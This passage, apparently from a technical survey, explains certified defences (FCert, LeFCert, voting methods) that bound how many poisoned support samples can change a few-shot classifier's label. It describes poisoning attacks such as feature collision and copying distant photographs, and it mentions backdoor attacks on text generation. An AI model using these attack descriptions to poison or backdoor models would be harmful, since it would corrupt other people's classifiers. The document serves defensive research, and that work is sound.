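The answer changes again if the classifier compares directions. Suppose the five clean stoat vectors point in nearly the same direction. Replacing three of them with vectors pointing the opposite way reverses the mean direction, because the three outweigh the remaining two. Replacing only two cannot reverse it. By Tyler's standard, the mean direction breaks down after three replacements, the same number as for the median distance. Davies and Gather, in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, agreed that no direction is "banned"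 in the way that a scale of zero is, and built on Tyler's suggestion that breakdown occurs when the direction becomes undefined. With vectors this close together, making the direction undefined also takes three replacements.

An estimate can become uninformative without approaching the edge of its range. Genton and Lucas (2005) considered a time series in which each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. One huge outlier drives the least-squares estimate of θ to 0, the centre of the range. They therefore defined breakdown as occurring when changes in the clean data can move the estimate only within a negligible set of values. They conceded that a discrete and finite parameter space might need a different measure of "negligible". A class label is such a case, because it can take only C values even on clean data.

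Oja (2005) suggested that an estimate breaks down when the set of values the attacker can produce no longer depends on the clean sample. By this criterion, the mean of non-negative numbers has a breakdown point of 1, but that can guarantee very little. Suppose the attacker has replaced four of five distances and the mean is 0.2. The warden can still infer that the one clean distance is at most 1, but this is hardly enough to tell a stoat from a weasel.

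Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, objected that these proposals ignored how far an estimate moves. They imagined a law that forced German insurers to assume a male life expectancy of 75. Under Genton and Lucas's definition, this constant has a breakdown point of 0, but the insurers could cope. A constant of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from the actual life expectancy.

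They also doubted that bounded estimates break down in any useful sense. They took 20 points with a rank correlation of −0.332 and moved them one at a time. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and exactly 1 after fourteen, and at every stage it described the current points reasonably well. By contrast, the median of 20 values stays near zero while the attacker moves nine of them far away, then jumps to about 100 at the tenth. The mean distance in the stoat example rises gradually with each replacement, as the correlation did, but the label still changes abruptly when a replacement takes the stoat score past the weasel score.

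The rejoinder contains a construction that can express this. If someone regards a particular value θ₀ as ruinous, the ordinary distance D* can be replaced with

D(θ₁, θ₂) = | 1/D*(θ₁, θ₀) − 1/D*(θ₂, θ₀) |,

which puts θ₀ infinitely far from every other value. Let θ₀ be the weasel score of 0.88. The stoat mean then breaks down after two replacements, exactly when the label can change. The construction requires a fixed θ₀, though, and an attacker who replaces weasel photographs moves it. Davies and Gather left it to each application whether such a definition is sensible.

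### Counting samples until accuracy is lost

For classification, He thought it reasonable to say that a procedure breaks down when it does no better than random guessing. This criterion measures performance over many test inputs, so damage to the estimates matters only if it increases the number of mistakes.

Contamination can affect an estimate much more than it affects the classifier's error rate. Ruwet and Haesbroeck, in *Impact of contamination on training and test error rates in statistical clustering*, studied a rule that assigns each number to the nearer of two centres. Its boundary is the midpoint between them, so centres at −3 and 3 give the same labels as centres at −1 and 1. When the centres are cluster means, a single distant outlier can have an unlimited influence on them. Yet for two equally large normal groups with equal spread, a tiny amount of contamination has no first-order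 effect on the error rate for clean test data. The error rate on the contaminated training data can even fall below the best achievable rate, so testing the classifier on its own support set cannot measure the damage.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) defines a breakdown number based on loss of accuracy. For a chosen error R and confidence level 1 − δ, it is the smallest number of arbitrary samples that must be added to N independent clean samples before the estimator no longer achieves an error of at most R with that confidence. Unlike the replacement breakdown point, it counts added samples and depends on the accuracy that the user wants. An estimator that always returns the same answer therefore has a high breakdown number only if that answer is accurate to within R.

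The paper's own estimators divide the data into blocks, average a loss within each block and take the median of the averages. Outliers that reach fewer than half the blocks cannot control that median. For a problem with d unknown coefficients and noise variance σ², the breakdown number is of the order of σ²d if the user demands the best achievable accuracy. It does not grow with the sample size N, because a larger sample also raises the accuracy that the user can demand. Past that number, the error grows with the share of outliers. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate how many poisoned photographs a classifier can tolerate when it has five per class.

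Lecué and Lerasle also explain why a classifier that minimised the number of training mistakes would be fairly robust. If |O| of N samples are bad, they change any fixed classifier's measured error rate by at most 2|O|/N, which is 0.2 when one photograph in ten is bad. But finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners minimise smoother losses such as the linear probe's. These losses have no upper limit, so a single sample can matter much more.

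A high breakdown number would not guarantee that an individual photograph keeps its label. Alparslan's attack barely reduced overall accuracy, so a classifier can be accurate even if one of its labels has a resistance of zero.

### Counting replacements until a decision changes

A hypothesis test is more like a two-class classifier than an estimator is, because it outputs a decision to accept or reject. Its resistance is the closest classical match to the resistance of a prediction. *Test Resistance* (Ylvisaker, 1977) defined a single-sample test's resistance to acceptance and its resistance to rejection, and calculated both for several standard tests. It proposed reporting them alongside the significance level, especially for large samples, and illustrated this with a large data set on the first digits of numbers.

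Statisticians later distinguished two versions of the idea. In 1990 Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy examined how much contamination can force a test's decision whatever the remaining data are. In 1996 Jian Zhang counted the replacements needed to reverse the decision on the sample at hand. If the score is a median of five distances, three replacements control it whatever the other two are. But in the stoat example, two replacements per class change the label, and the warden needs the count for that sample rather than for the worst or best possible one.

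*Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) shows that the forced-decision count can be only a rough guide to a test's behaviour. The test checks whether the noise in a regression has constant variance. At the default setting, an attacker can force a rejection by replacing about 8% of the observations, all in one part of the data. In simulations with 10% contamination scattered at random, the false rejection rate rose only to between 7% and 11%. Concentrated outliers, however, distorted the test well before they reached the 8% limit.

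Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, connect Zhang's count to the movement of estimates. For a threshold η, they define

BP(η) = (1/n) · min { m : |T(y) − T(x)| ≥ η for some y that differs from x in at most m places }.

Letting η go to infinity recovers the classical breakdown point. Davies and Gather had argued that replacing infinity with a finite number would destroy the simplicity of the definition, and the version with finite η does depend on the data. In simulations with 1,000 observations, samples with heavier tails tended to allow larger shifts at the same contamination level, which the classical breakdown point does not reflect.

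Conversely, m replacements can move an estimate only so far, a limit Ke and Avella Medina call the m-sensitivity. In the stoat example, one, two and three replacements can raise the stoat median by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, respectively, and lower the weasel median by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. One replacement per class can reduce the margin of 0.4 by only 0.2, which leaves the label unchanged, but two per class can move the medians by a combined 0.5, which is enough to change it.

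Margins have the same effect in their experiments on hypothesis tests. They drew samples of 500 to 2,000 observations from normal distributions with various means and tested whether the mean was zero. Among samples that led to rejection, the share of observations that had to be replaced to reverse the decision rose with the true mean's distance from zero.

The exact formulas cover samples of single numbers, while a support set consists of long feature vectors. But if the encoder is frozen and the test photograph is fixed, the distances from that photograph to the support samples in each class form a sample of single numbers. The attacker's best move is then to replace the smallest or largest distances, so a proof needs to cover only those cases.

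## A certificate from trimmed distances

FCert, the defence of Wang and colleagues, classifies a test photograph by its distances to each class's support samples. Its proof uses the same distances to bound how far T replacements can move each class's score. If the predicted class still has the lowest score in the worst case, the replacements cannot change the label.

### Scoring a class by its middle distances

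FCert labels a test photograph u in four steps.

1. For each class, compute the distance from g(u) to the feature vector of each of the K support samples.
2. Sort the distances in ascending order, d(1) ≤ d(2) ≤ … ≤ d(K).
3. Remove the K′ smallest and the K′ largest and average the rest. The score is R = [d(K′+1) + … + d(K−K′)] / (K − 2K′).
4. Choose the class with the lowest score.

The user sets K′, which can be at most ⌊(K−1)/2⌋ so that at least one distance is left to average. Wang and colleagues use this maximum and squared Euclidean distance by default. With five photographs per class, the score is then the median distance.

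Trimming the largest distances guards against an attacker, who can push a stoat photograph far away from the test photograph. Trimming the smallest guards against feature collision, which places a "weasel" photograph very close to the test photograph, but it also removes the clean photographs most similar to the test photograph.

The nearest class mean averages the feature vectors in each class and then measures the distance from the test photograph to that average. FCert measures the distance to each support photograph, trims these distances, and averages the rest. It never computes a class centre, so it only has to trim single numbers, however many features the encoder produces. Which photographs it discards also depends on the test photograph. FCert may discard a night-time picture of a stoat when the test photograph was taken in daylight, but use it when the test photograph was also taken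 at night.

### One replaced sample, one changed distance

The proof relies only on the fact that replacing T support samples in a class changes at most T of its K distances. This holds because each distance depends only on one support sample, the test photograph and the encoder. If the user rescaled all the features by an average over the support set, one bad photograph could change every distance and the proof would fail.

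A replacement image contributes only one number to the list, whether it looks normal or absurd and whether it differs from the old image in one feature or in all of them.

An attacker can swap the labels of one stoat photograph and one weasel photograph. The threat model rules out relabeling only the stoat, because that would leave four photographs labeled stoat and six labeled weasel, and the user insists on five of each. The swap replaces one sample in each class, so it counts as two replacements under a Group Attack and as one per class under an Individual Attack.

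### How far T replacements can move a score

Wang and colleagues give an example with the distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and K′ = 1. The clean score is the average of 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. An attacker who can replace one sample raises the score most by changing the 1 to 5 or more. Trimming then removes the 2 and the new value, and the score is the average of 3, 4 and 5, which is 4. Changing the 1 to 1,000 doesn't raise the score any further, because trimming removes the 1,000 as well.

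The replacement has moved the averaging window one place to the right along the clean list. To lower the score, the attacker replaces the 5 with a value of 1 or less, which moves the window one place to the left and gives the average of 1, 2 and 3.

A short counting argument shows that this is the worst case in general. Let e(i) be the i-th smallest distance after the attack.

1. Take the i + T smallest clean distances. The attacker has replaced at most T of them, so at least i are still in the list.
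2. At least i of the new distances are therefore no larger than d(i+T), which means that e(i) ≤ d(i+T).
3. The same argument from the other end of the list gives e(i) ≥ d(i−T).

Averaging these inequalities over the window gives an upper bound U and a lower bound L for the score after T replacements:

U(T) = [d(K′+1+T) + … + d(K−K′+T)] / (K − 2K′)

L(T) = [d(K′+1−T) + … + d(K−K′−T)] / (K − 2K′).

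If T ≤ K′, both windows stay inside the list, and the worst-case score is an average of clean distances wherever the attacker puts the poisoned samples.

Wang and colleagues instead prove the bounds by an exchange argument. They take any attack, change it so that it replaces the T smallest distances, and then set all the new values to d(K). Neither step lowers the score, so no attack can beat the resulting one.

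### From two scores to a certified size

Under an Individual Attack, the attacker can replace T support samples in each class, raising the predicted class's score and lowering every other class's score. The label is safe if the predicted class's U(T) is below L(T) for every other class.

Under a Group Attack, the attacker divides T replacements among the classes. Only the predicted class and one rival matter, because a replacement in a third class affects neither of their scores. The label is safe if, for every rival and every t from 0 to T, the predicted class's U(t) is below the rival's L(T − t).

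Suppose the stoat distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weasel distances are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and K′ = 2.

| Replacements in the class | Highest stoat score | Lowest weasel score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |

The stoat score is still lower after one replacement per class (4 against 5), but not after two per class, so the certified size under an Individual Attack is 1. Under a Group Attack it is 2, because the stoat score stays lower whether the attacker replaces two stoats (5 against 6), one of each (4 against 5) or two weasels (3 against 4). Since the two sizes can differ, the official code of Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) certifies each type of attack in a separate run.

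The certified poisoning size T* is the largest T up to K′ that passes the relevant test. Upper bounds never fall and lower bounds never rise as T grows, so if one T fails, every larger T fails too. FCert can therefore find T* by binary search, which takes three checks with fifteen photographs per class and K′ = 7.

### Copies are enough

A certificate can be valid but far too low, and *Run-Off Election* (2023), a paper on voting defences, aims to raise earlier bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that their own bound cannot be raised without further assumptions, because some attack with T* + 1 replacements changes the label or produces a tie.

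Their attack needs no specially crafted image. The attacker raises the stoat score as far as the bound allows by overwriting stoat photographs with copies of the one farthest from the test photograph, and lowers the weasel score by overwriting weasel photographs with copies of the nearest one. In the table's example, copying the farthest stoat over the two nearest stoats and the nearest weasel over the two farthest weasels changes the scores to 5 for stoat and 4 for weasel. The label changes to weasel even though every photograph in the set is genuine and correctly labelled.

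A duplicate check would catch copies, but other photographs at similar distances would have the same effect. The bounds therefore don't depend on the attacker's skill at altering images.

### One replacement more than K′

When T = K′ + 1, the shifted window runs past the end of the clean list and includes a distance the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues treat the upper bound as arbitrarily large from this point on, so their search stops at K′. The lower bound stays finite because no distance is below 0.

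If distances have a maximum, the upper bound is finite too. Lai and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and lies between 0 and 2. Their classifier also compares photographs with the text of each class name, but it reduces to FCert when the text has no weight. They fill the places beyond the end of the list with 2s. Written as an average, their upper bound is

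U(T) = [d(K′+1+T) + … + d(K) + 2(T − K′)] / (K − 2K′), for K′ < T ≤ K − K′ − 1.

For the lower bound, they fill the places before the start of the list with 0s. (Anyone implementing these formulas should sort the distances in ascending order, although the paper describes them as descending.)

Suppose the stoat distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the weasel distances are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3, and K′ = 1. Replacing two stoat samples can raise the stoat score to (0.2 + 0.3 + 2)/3 = 0.83, which is still below the weasel score of 1.17. Replacing one sample from each class gives, at worst, 0.23 for stoat and 1.10 for weasel, and replacing two weasel samples gives 0.17 and 0.70. The label therefore stays stoat under any two replacements, but a search that stops at K′ reports a certified size of only 1.

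So the tightness theorem needs a qualification. If the search stops because the test fails, T* cannot be improved. If it stops only because it has reached K′, the test might still have passed at K′ + 1.

A maximum distance makes no difference with five photographs and the default K′ = 2, because three replacements control the median and the attacker doesn't need extreme distances. Three copies of the farthest weasel photograph, labelled "stoat", raise the stoat median to at least the farthest weasel distance, which is never below the weasel median. With ten photographs and K′ = 4, the window contains two distances, and one of them is still clean after five replacements in a class. In that case, a maximum distance can sometimes add one to the certified size.

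### An unchanged label can be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so it also holds for wrong labels. If FCert labels a weasel as a stoat with a certified size of 2, replacing any two support samples cannot correct the label.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) distinguish certificates of stability from certificates of correctness in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. They point out that a learner that answers "negative" regardless of its training data is perfectly stable. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) makes the same objection to certificates against altered test inputs, since a constant function also satisfies them. The vote-counting defences described below certify stability too, as *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) notes of one of them.

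Balcan and colleagues propose a learner that outputs a label y and a level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules and the attacker has corrupted at most a share η of the training data. The learner gives this guarantee only where all the rules that make few mistakes on the training data predict the same label. To check this for a test input, it can add many copies of the input to the training data under each possible label in turn, refit, and count the best rule's mistakes. They also prove that no learner can give such a guarantee where the low-error rules disagree.

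The warden cannot get a useful guarantee of this kind from linear rules. The ten support photographs and the test photograph make eleven points in a space of several hundred features. Unless the points are arranged very unusually, some linear boundary fits any labelling of them. So even if nobody has poisoned anything, one linear rule that fits the whole support set classifies the test photograph as a stoat and another classifies it as a weasel. To certify correctness, the warden would have to assume a much narrower class of rules, whereas certifying stability requires no assumption about the true rule.

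### Certifying from a set that may be poisoned

The warden has a support set D′ and never sees the clean set D. A certified size of T* computed from D′ still covers D if the attacker replaced at most T* photographs, because the number of places where the two sets differ is the same whichever set we start from.

The warden still needs a reason from outside the certificate to believe that the attacker replaced no more than T* samples. If the attacker swaps all ten labels, FCert gives the wrong label with the same certified size that the right label had before. The certificate is valid, but the clean set lies far outside the range it covers.

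An attacker can also shrink a certificate without changing the label. If the clean set D has a certified size of r and the attacker replaces t ≤ r photographs to produce D′, every set within r − t replacements of D′ is within r of D. The warden will therefore compute a size of at least r − t, but it may be no larger. To guarantee that a warden with T bad photographs still computes a size of at least T, the clean set needs a certified size of at least 2T. With five photographs per class, the certified size never exceeds 2, so this guarantee covers at most one bad photograph.

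Researchers usually compute certified accuracy from clean support sets, so a user with a poisoned set may certify fewer labels than the published figure suggests.

### Several test photographs at once

Each FCert certificate assumes that the attacker uses all T replacements against one test photograph. In practice, the attacker must use the same poisoned support set for every test photograph. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two test inputs. Three poisoned samples can change either label but not both. Certifying the inputs one at a time therefore gives a certified accuracy of 0 for three poisoned samples, although the classifier always gets at least one input right under such an attack.

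Lai and colleagues reduce this pessimism by considering every way of dividing T replacements among the classes. For each division, they count the test inputs whose certificate fails, and they report the largest count. Their bound is still somewhat pessimistic because it lets the attacker choose different photographs within a class for each test input.

### Certificates from votes

Before FCert, certified defences against poisoning mostly counted votes. Suppose the winning label has s votes and the runner-up has s′. A corrupted voter can at worst switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Ignoring ties, the winning label still wins with up to ⌈(s − s′)/2⌉ − 1 corrupted voters. The methods differ in what the voters are and how many of them one poisoned sample can corrupt.

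In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the k support samples closest to the test input vote with their labels. Jia and colleagues show that one bad sample corrupts only one vote. With k = 5, if the nearest photographs are all labelled stoat, the classifier still predicts stoat after two of them are replaced.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to divide the training data into disjoint parts and trains one classifier on each part. The hash depends only on the sample (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so tampering with one sample cannot move any other sample to a different part. Adding or removing a sample affects one vote. Replacing a sample can affect two, because the new version may land in a different part, so five unanimous classifiers tolerate only one replacement.

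Hashing also works poorly for small support sets. If it spreads the warden's ten photographs over five parts at random, about a third of the parts will contain no stoat. The warden could instead assign photographs to parts by their position in the set. Replacing a photograph would then change only one part, and five unanimous classifiers would tolerate two replacements.

Bagging trains each classifier on a random subsample, drawn with replacement. If r of n samples are bad, a subsample of size k avoids them all with probability (1 − r/n)^k. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that, apart from a small rounding term, the label survives r replacements if

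2[1 − (1 − r/n)^k] < p − p′,

where p and p′ are the probabilities that a classifier trained on a random clean subsample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. They prove that no better bound exists without assumptions about how the individual classifiers learn. The user has to estimate p and p′ from a limited number of subsamples, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. FCert's certificate involves no such estimate.

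In the warden's case, a subsample of two photographs contains only weasels a quarter of the time, and a classifier trained on it can hardly answer "stoat". The gap p − p′ is therefore at most 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even for an easy photograph of a stoat. Replacing one of the ten photographs makes the left side 0.38, and replacing two makes it 0.72, so bagging certifies one replacement but not two, and no other subsample size changes that.

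Later methods control more carefully how many votes each sample can affect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replace bagging's random subsamples with ones chosen by a hash function. They also calculate how many predictions an attacker can change at once. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several classifiers. Voting defences have since spread to text generation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* reports that voting cuts the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

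### A majority is a median

Vote counting and FCert's sliding window turn out to be closely related. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, start from the number of replacements that it takes to push a median past a threshold ξ. For an odd number n of values, the median cannot exceed ξ as long as the number of replacements is at most

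(number of values ≤ ξ) − ⌈n/2⌉.

The paper's example uses the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with a threshold of ξ = 5.4. The median is below the threshold as long as at least three values are. Four are, so the median stays below it after any one value is replaced.

With two classes and each vote counted as −1 or +1, the majority label is the median vote, and the formula gives how many votes can be corrupted without changing that label. With four votes against one, this is again 4 − 3 = 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for two classes and an odd number of votes, their count agrees with the certificates for nearest neighbours and for disjoint partitions.

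FCert's bounds follow the same rule when the score is a median. After T replacements, the highest possible stoat score is d(K′+1+T), which is at most ξ exactly when at least K′ + 1 + T stoat distances are at most ξ. Since ⌈K/2⌉ = K′ + 1, this is the same count as Hammoudeh and Lowd's. With two classes, FCert certifies T replacements per class exactly when some threshold has at least K′ + 1 + T stoat distances at or below it and at least K′ + 1 + T weasel distances above it. With five photographs per class and T = 2, every stoat photograph must be closer to the test image than every weasel photograph.

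In that situation, the five nearest photographs are all stoats. The nearest-neighbour certificate then allows two replacements in total, which guarantees only one per class, while FCert guarantees two per class. Part of the difference comes from the proof rather than the classifier. Even with two bad photographs in each class, the three clean stoats would outvote the two bad weasels, but the nearest-neighbour theorem doesn't use the fixed number of photographs per class, so it doesn't cover this case.

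Most voting certificates also assume that one bad sample can completely corrupt a classifier's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption and consider it often far too pessimistic. In their example with the values 2 to 6, suppose changing the four values below the threshold ξ takes 3, 4, 5 and 6 bad samples. The attacker must change two of them to move the median past ξ, which requires at least 3 + 4 = 7 bad samples, so the prediction survives six. This refinement would not improve FCert, because a single replaced photograph can move its own distance from one end of the list to the other.

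The number of samples a median can tolerate also depends on whether the number of photographs per class is fixed. If an attacker can add or remove values but not replace them, each change moves the median by only half a place. The median in the same example then tolerates two changes, but only one replacement. A warden who accepts extra photographs from strangers but never lets them overwrite existing ones faces this weaker attack. FCert's formulas do not cover this attack as they stand, because they assume that every class keeps exactly K samples.

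## Measured tolerance, and what it takes to pass one half

FCert computes a certified size for every test image, and the typical size depends on how well the encoder separates the classes. Wang and colleagues measured it with CLIP and DINOv2 features on three image collections: CUB200-2011, which covers 200 bird species, CIFAR-FS, which has 100 classes of very small images, and tieredImageNet, which has 608 classes from ImageNet. In each setting they drew 20 support sets and tested one image per class with each, so a 5-way result rests on 100 test images and a 15-way result on 300.

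On clean support sets, FCert was about as accurate as class means and the linear probe. Those two methods have no certificate, so Wang and colleagues attacked them with feature collisions and recorded their remaining accuracy. FCert's certified accuracy, which holds under every permitted attack, was higher than both.

FCert also did better than bagging, partition voting and nearest neighbours, although the settings put bagging at a disadvantage. Each of the 1,000 classifiers in bagging used only C random support samples, and with five classes about 33% of such subsamples contain no example of the correct class. The ranking was the same for text, where the team classified newsgroup posts on 20 topics with embeddings from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI.

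A smaller test on the bird photographs, with 15 classes, 15 photographs per class and K′ = 5, shows both limits on FCert. Under one particular attack on every class, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.0% with four bad photographs per class and to 53.6% with six. Six is one more than K′, so one distance chosen by the attacker enters the average, but accuracy did not fall to zero until there were eight bad photographs, more than half of the class. A variant that gave more weight to the photographs most similar to the test photograph was only 40.7% accurate with six, probably because colliding photographs are designed to be very similar to it.

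### Adding the class names

Lai and colleagues published a stronger classifier, LeFCert, in October 2025. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it can turn the phrase "A photo of a stoat" into a vector that can be compared with its image features. The warden types the class names, and an attacker who controls only the support photographs cannot change them.

For one class, let t be the vector of its name. Let p(1) ≤ … ≤ p(K) be the distances from the test photograph u to the support photographs, and let q(1) ≤ … ≤ q(K) be the distances from the support photographs to t. LeFCert discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest of each list and computes

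R = [p(K′+1) + … + p(K−K′)] + λ · q̄ · d(u, t),

where q̄ is the average of the remaining q's and λ sets the weight of the text. The class with the lowest score wins. For images, Lai and colleagues set λ to 25.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each class has five photographs, the median p is 0.30 for stoat and 0.35 for weasel, and q̄ is 0.70 for both. The test photograph lies 0.70 from the word "stoat" and 0.74 from "weasel". The scores are then 12.55 for stoat and 13.30 for weasel. Of the 0.75 margin, 0.05 comes from the photographs and 0.70 from the names. An attacker can still influence the names' contribution through q̄. Raising the stoat q̄ from 0.70 to 0.72 adds 0.35 to the stoat score.

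The worst case again comes from sliding a window along each sorted list. For T ≤ K′ replacements in a class,

U(T) = [p(K′+1+T) + … + p(K−K′+T)] + λ · d(u, t) · [q(K′+1+T) + … + q(K−K′+T)] / (K − 2K′)

L(T) = [p(K′+1−T) + … + p(K−K′−T)] + λ · d(u, t) · [q(K′+1−T) + … + q(K−K′−T)] / (K − 2K′).

As before, the formulas need ascending order, which is how a lemma in the proof sorts the distances.

The proof bounds the two parts of the score separately, as if the attacker could replace one set of photographs to move the p's and another to move the q's. The bound is therefore valid but may be looser than necessary, and FCert's tightness theorem does not carry over. Lai and colleagues wanted a class name to count for more when the photographs match it well. Once distances replace similarities, the weight λq̄ instead shrinks as the match improves, though this does not affect the guarantee.

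### Results with ten photographs per class

The table gives certified accuracy in 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP, where T is the total number of replacements in the support set of 50.

| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | Partition voting | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0 |
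| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | Partition voting | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 | Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 | Partition voting | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0 |
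| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0 |

Each figure comes from ten support sets with five test images each, so one image changes it by 0.02. At T = 3, FCert leads partition voting by six images on CIFAR-FS and two on tieredImageNet, and ties it on CUB200-2011. At T = 1, partition voting is ahead on two of the three datasets. These differences are too small to rank the two methods. LeFCert leads FCert at T = 3 by nine to twelve images on every dataset, which is hard to attribute to chance.

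On the bird photographs, clean accuracy was 0.96 with and without the names, but the names raised certified accuracy at T = 3 from 0.66 to 0.84 by widening the margins of labels that were already correct.

Every method falls to zero at T = 5. The attacker can put all five poisoned photographs, a tenth of the support set, into one class, where they make up half. The one-half ceiling for ten photographs is four, and ten unanimous votes also survive only four corruptions. LeFCert's formulas extend to T = 5 because cosine distance has a maximum of 2. However, the upper bound then includes distances of 2, and no test image had a large enough margin to offset them.

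Both teams found that trimming as much as possible gave the best certified accuracy, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The median's extra variance on clean data is considerable for a single estimate, but it has little effect when the classifier only has to rank a few classes.

### Margins run out before the ceiling

Lai and colleagues also ran a second protocol with a single support set and 100 test inputs per class, and reported results for every T up to 5. They used two image collections and two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, where the task is to assign scientific papers to topics. The encoder for the networks is GraphCLIP, a counterpart of CLIP for graphs. The sum of the certified accuracies from T = 1 to T = 4 is the average certified size, counting misclassified inputs as zero, and it can be at most 4.

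| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.84 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0 | 2.71 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0 | 3.45 |
| Cora | FCert | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.55 |
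| Cora | LeFCert | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.72 |
| CiteSeer | FCert | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.14 |
| CiteSeer | LeFCert | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.65 |

On CIFAR-FS, FCert labels 85% of the images correctly but certifies only 37% at T = 4. The other 48% are not certified, even though the trimmed mean itself tolerates four replacements. FCert's bound is tight below the ceiling, so for each of those images, some attack with at most four replacements changes the label or produces a tie.

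To withstand four replacements in its own class, an image must on average be closer to the two most distant support images in that class than to the support images at middle distances in every other class. Many images of only 32 by 32 pixels do not meet this condition. The citation networks are harder still, and FCert's average certified size on CiteSeer is barely more than one.

All the test inputs share one support set, so these figures describe that set better than they describe the method. At T = 3, FCert certifies 0.72 of the CIFAR-FS images under the first protocol and 0.61 under the second. A user with a different set of ten photographs per class should expect a difference of this size. The figures also depend on the counting method. When Lai and colleagues limit the attacker to one shared attack on all the test images, LeFCert's figure on tieredImageNet at T = 4 rises from 0.71 to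 0.85.

Class names also make it possible to pass one half without trimming. CLIP can label a photograph by the nearest class name alone, without any support photographs. The attacker then has nothing to replace, so every label has an unlimited certified size and certified accuracy equals clean accuracy at every T. Like the constant estimator, this classifier has a breakdown point of 1, but it may also be accurate. Lai and colleagues call the performance of such classifiers limited but report no certified results for one, so it is unclear how much of LeFCert's 0.96 depends on the ten photographs per class. For a warden whose animals have names that CLIP knows, the first thing to check is CLIP's accuracy with the names alone.

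### Seven bad photographs out of ten

One variant, LeFCert-LD, certifies 48% of the tieredImageNet images at T = 7, when the attacker can alter seven of the ten photographs in a class. This attacker is much weaker than one who can replace photographs, because each altered photograph must stay within a Euclidean distance of r = 0.1 from the original, measured over its pixels.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this limit is tiny. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every one by the smallest step in an 8-bit image would come to 1.5, fifteen times the limit. The attacker can change about 650 of them by one step each.

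A small change to the pixels can still move a feature vector a long way, which is how feature collision works. LeFCert-LD prevents this with a technique that Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, developed to protect test images. They replace the encoder g with its average over noisy copies of the image,

gₛ(x) = E[g(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If g always returns vectors of length 1, then

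‖gₛ(x) − gₛ(x′)‖ ≤ √(2/π)/σ · ‖x − x′‖.

1. Move the image slightly in a direction v of length 1. The smoothed features change at the rate E[g(x + ε)(ε·v)]/σ².
2. Since g has length 1, the length of this vector is at most the average of |ε·v|, divided by σ².
3. The product ε·v is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the average of |ε·v| is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives the constant.

With σ = 1 the constant is 0.80, so a pixel change of 0.1 moves the features by at most 0.08. The distance from an altered photograph to the test photograph or the class name therefore changes by at most 0.08. LeFCert-LD tries every choice of T photographs in a class, shifts their distances by this amount and takes the worst score.

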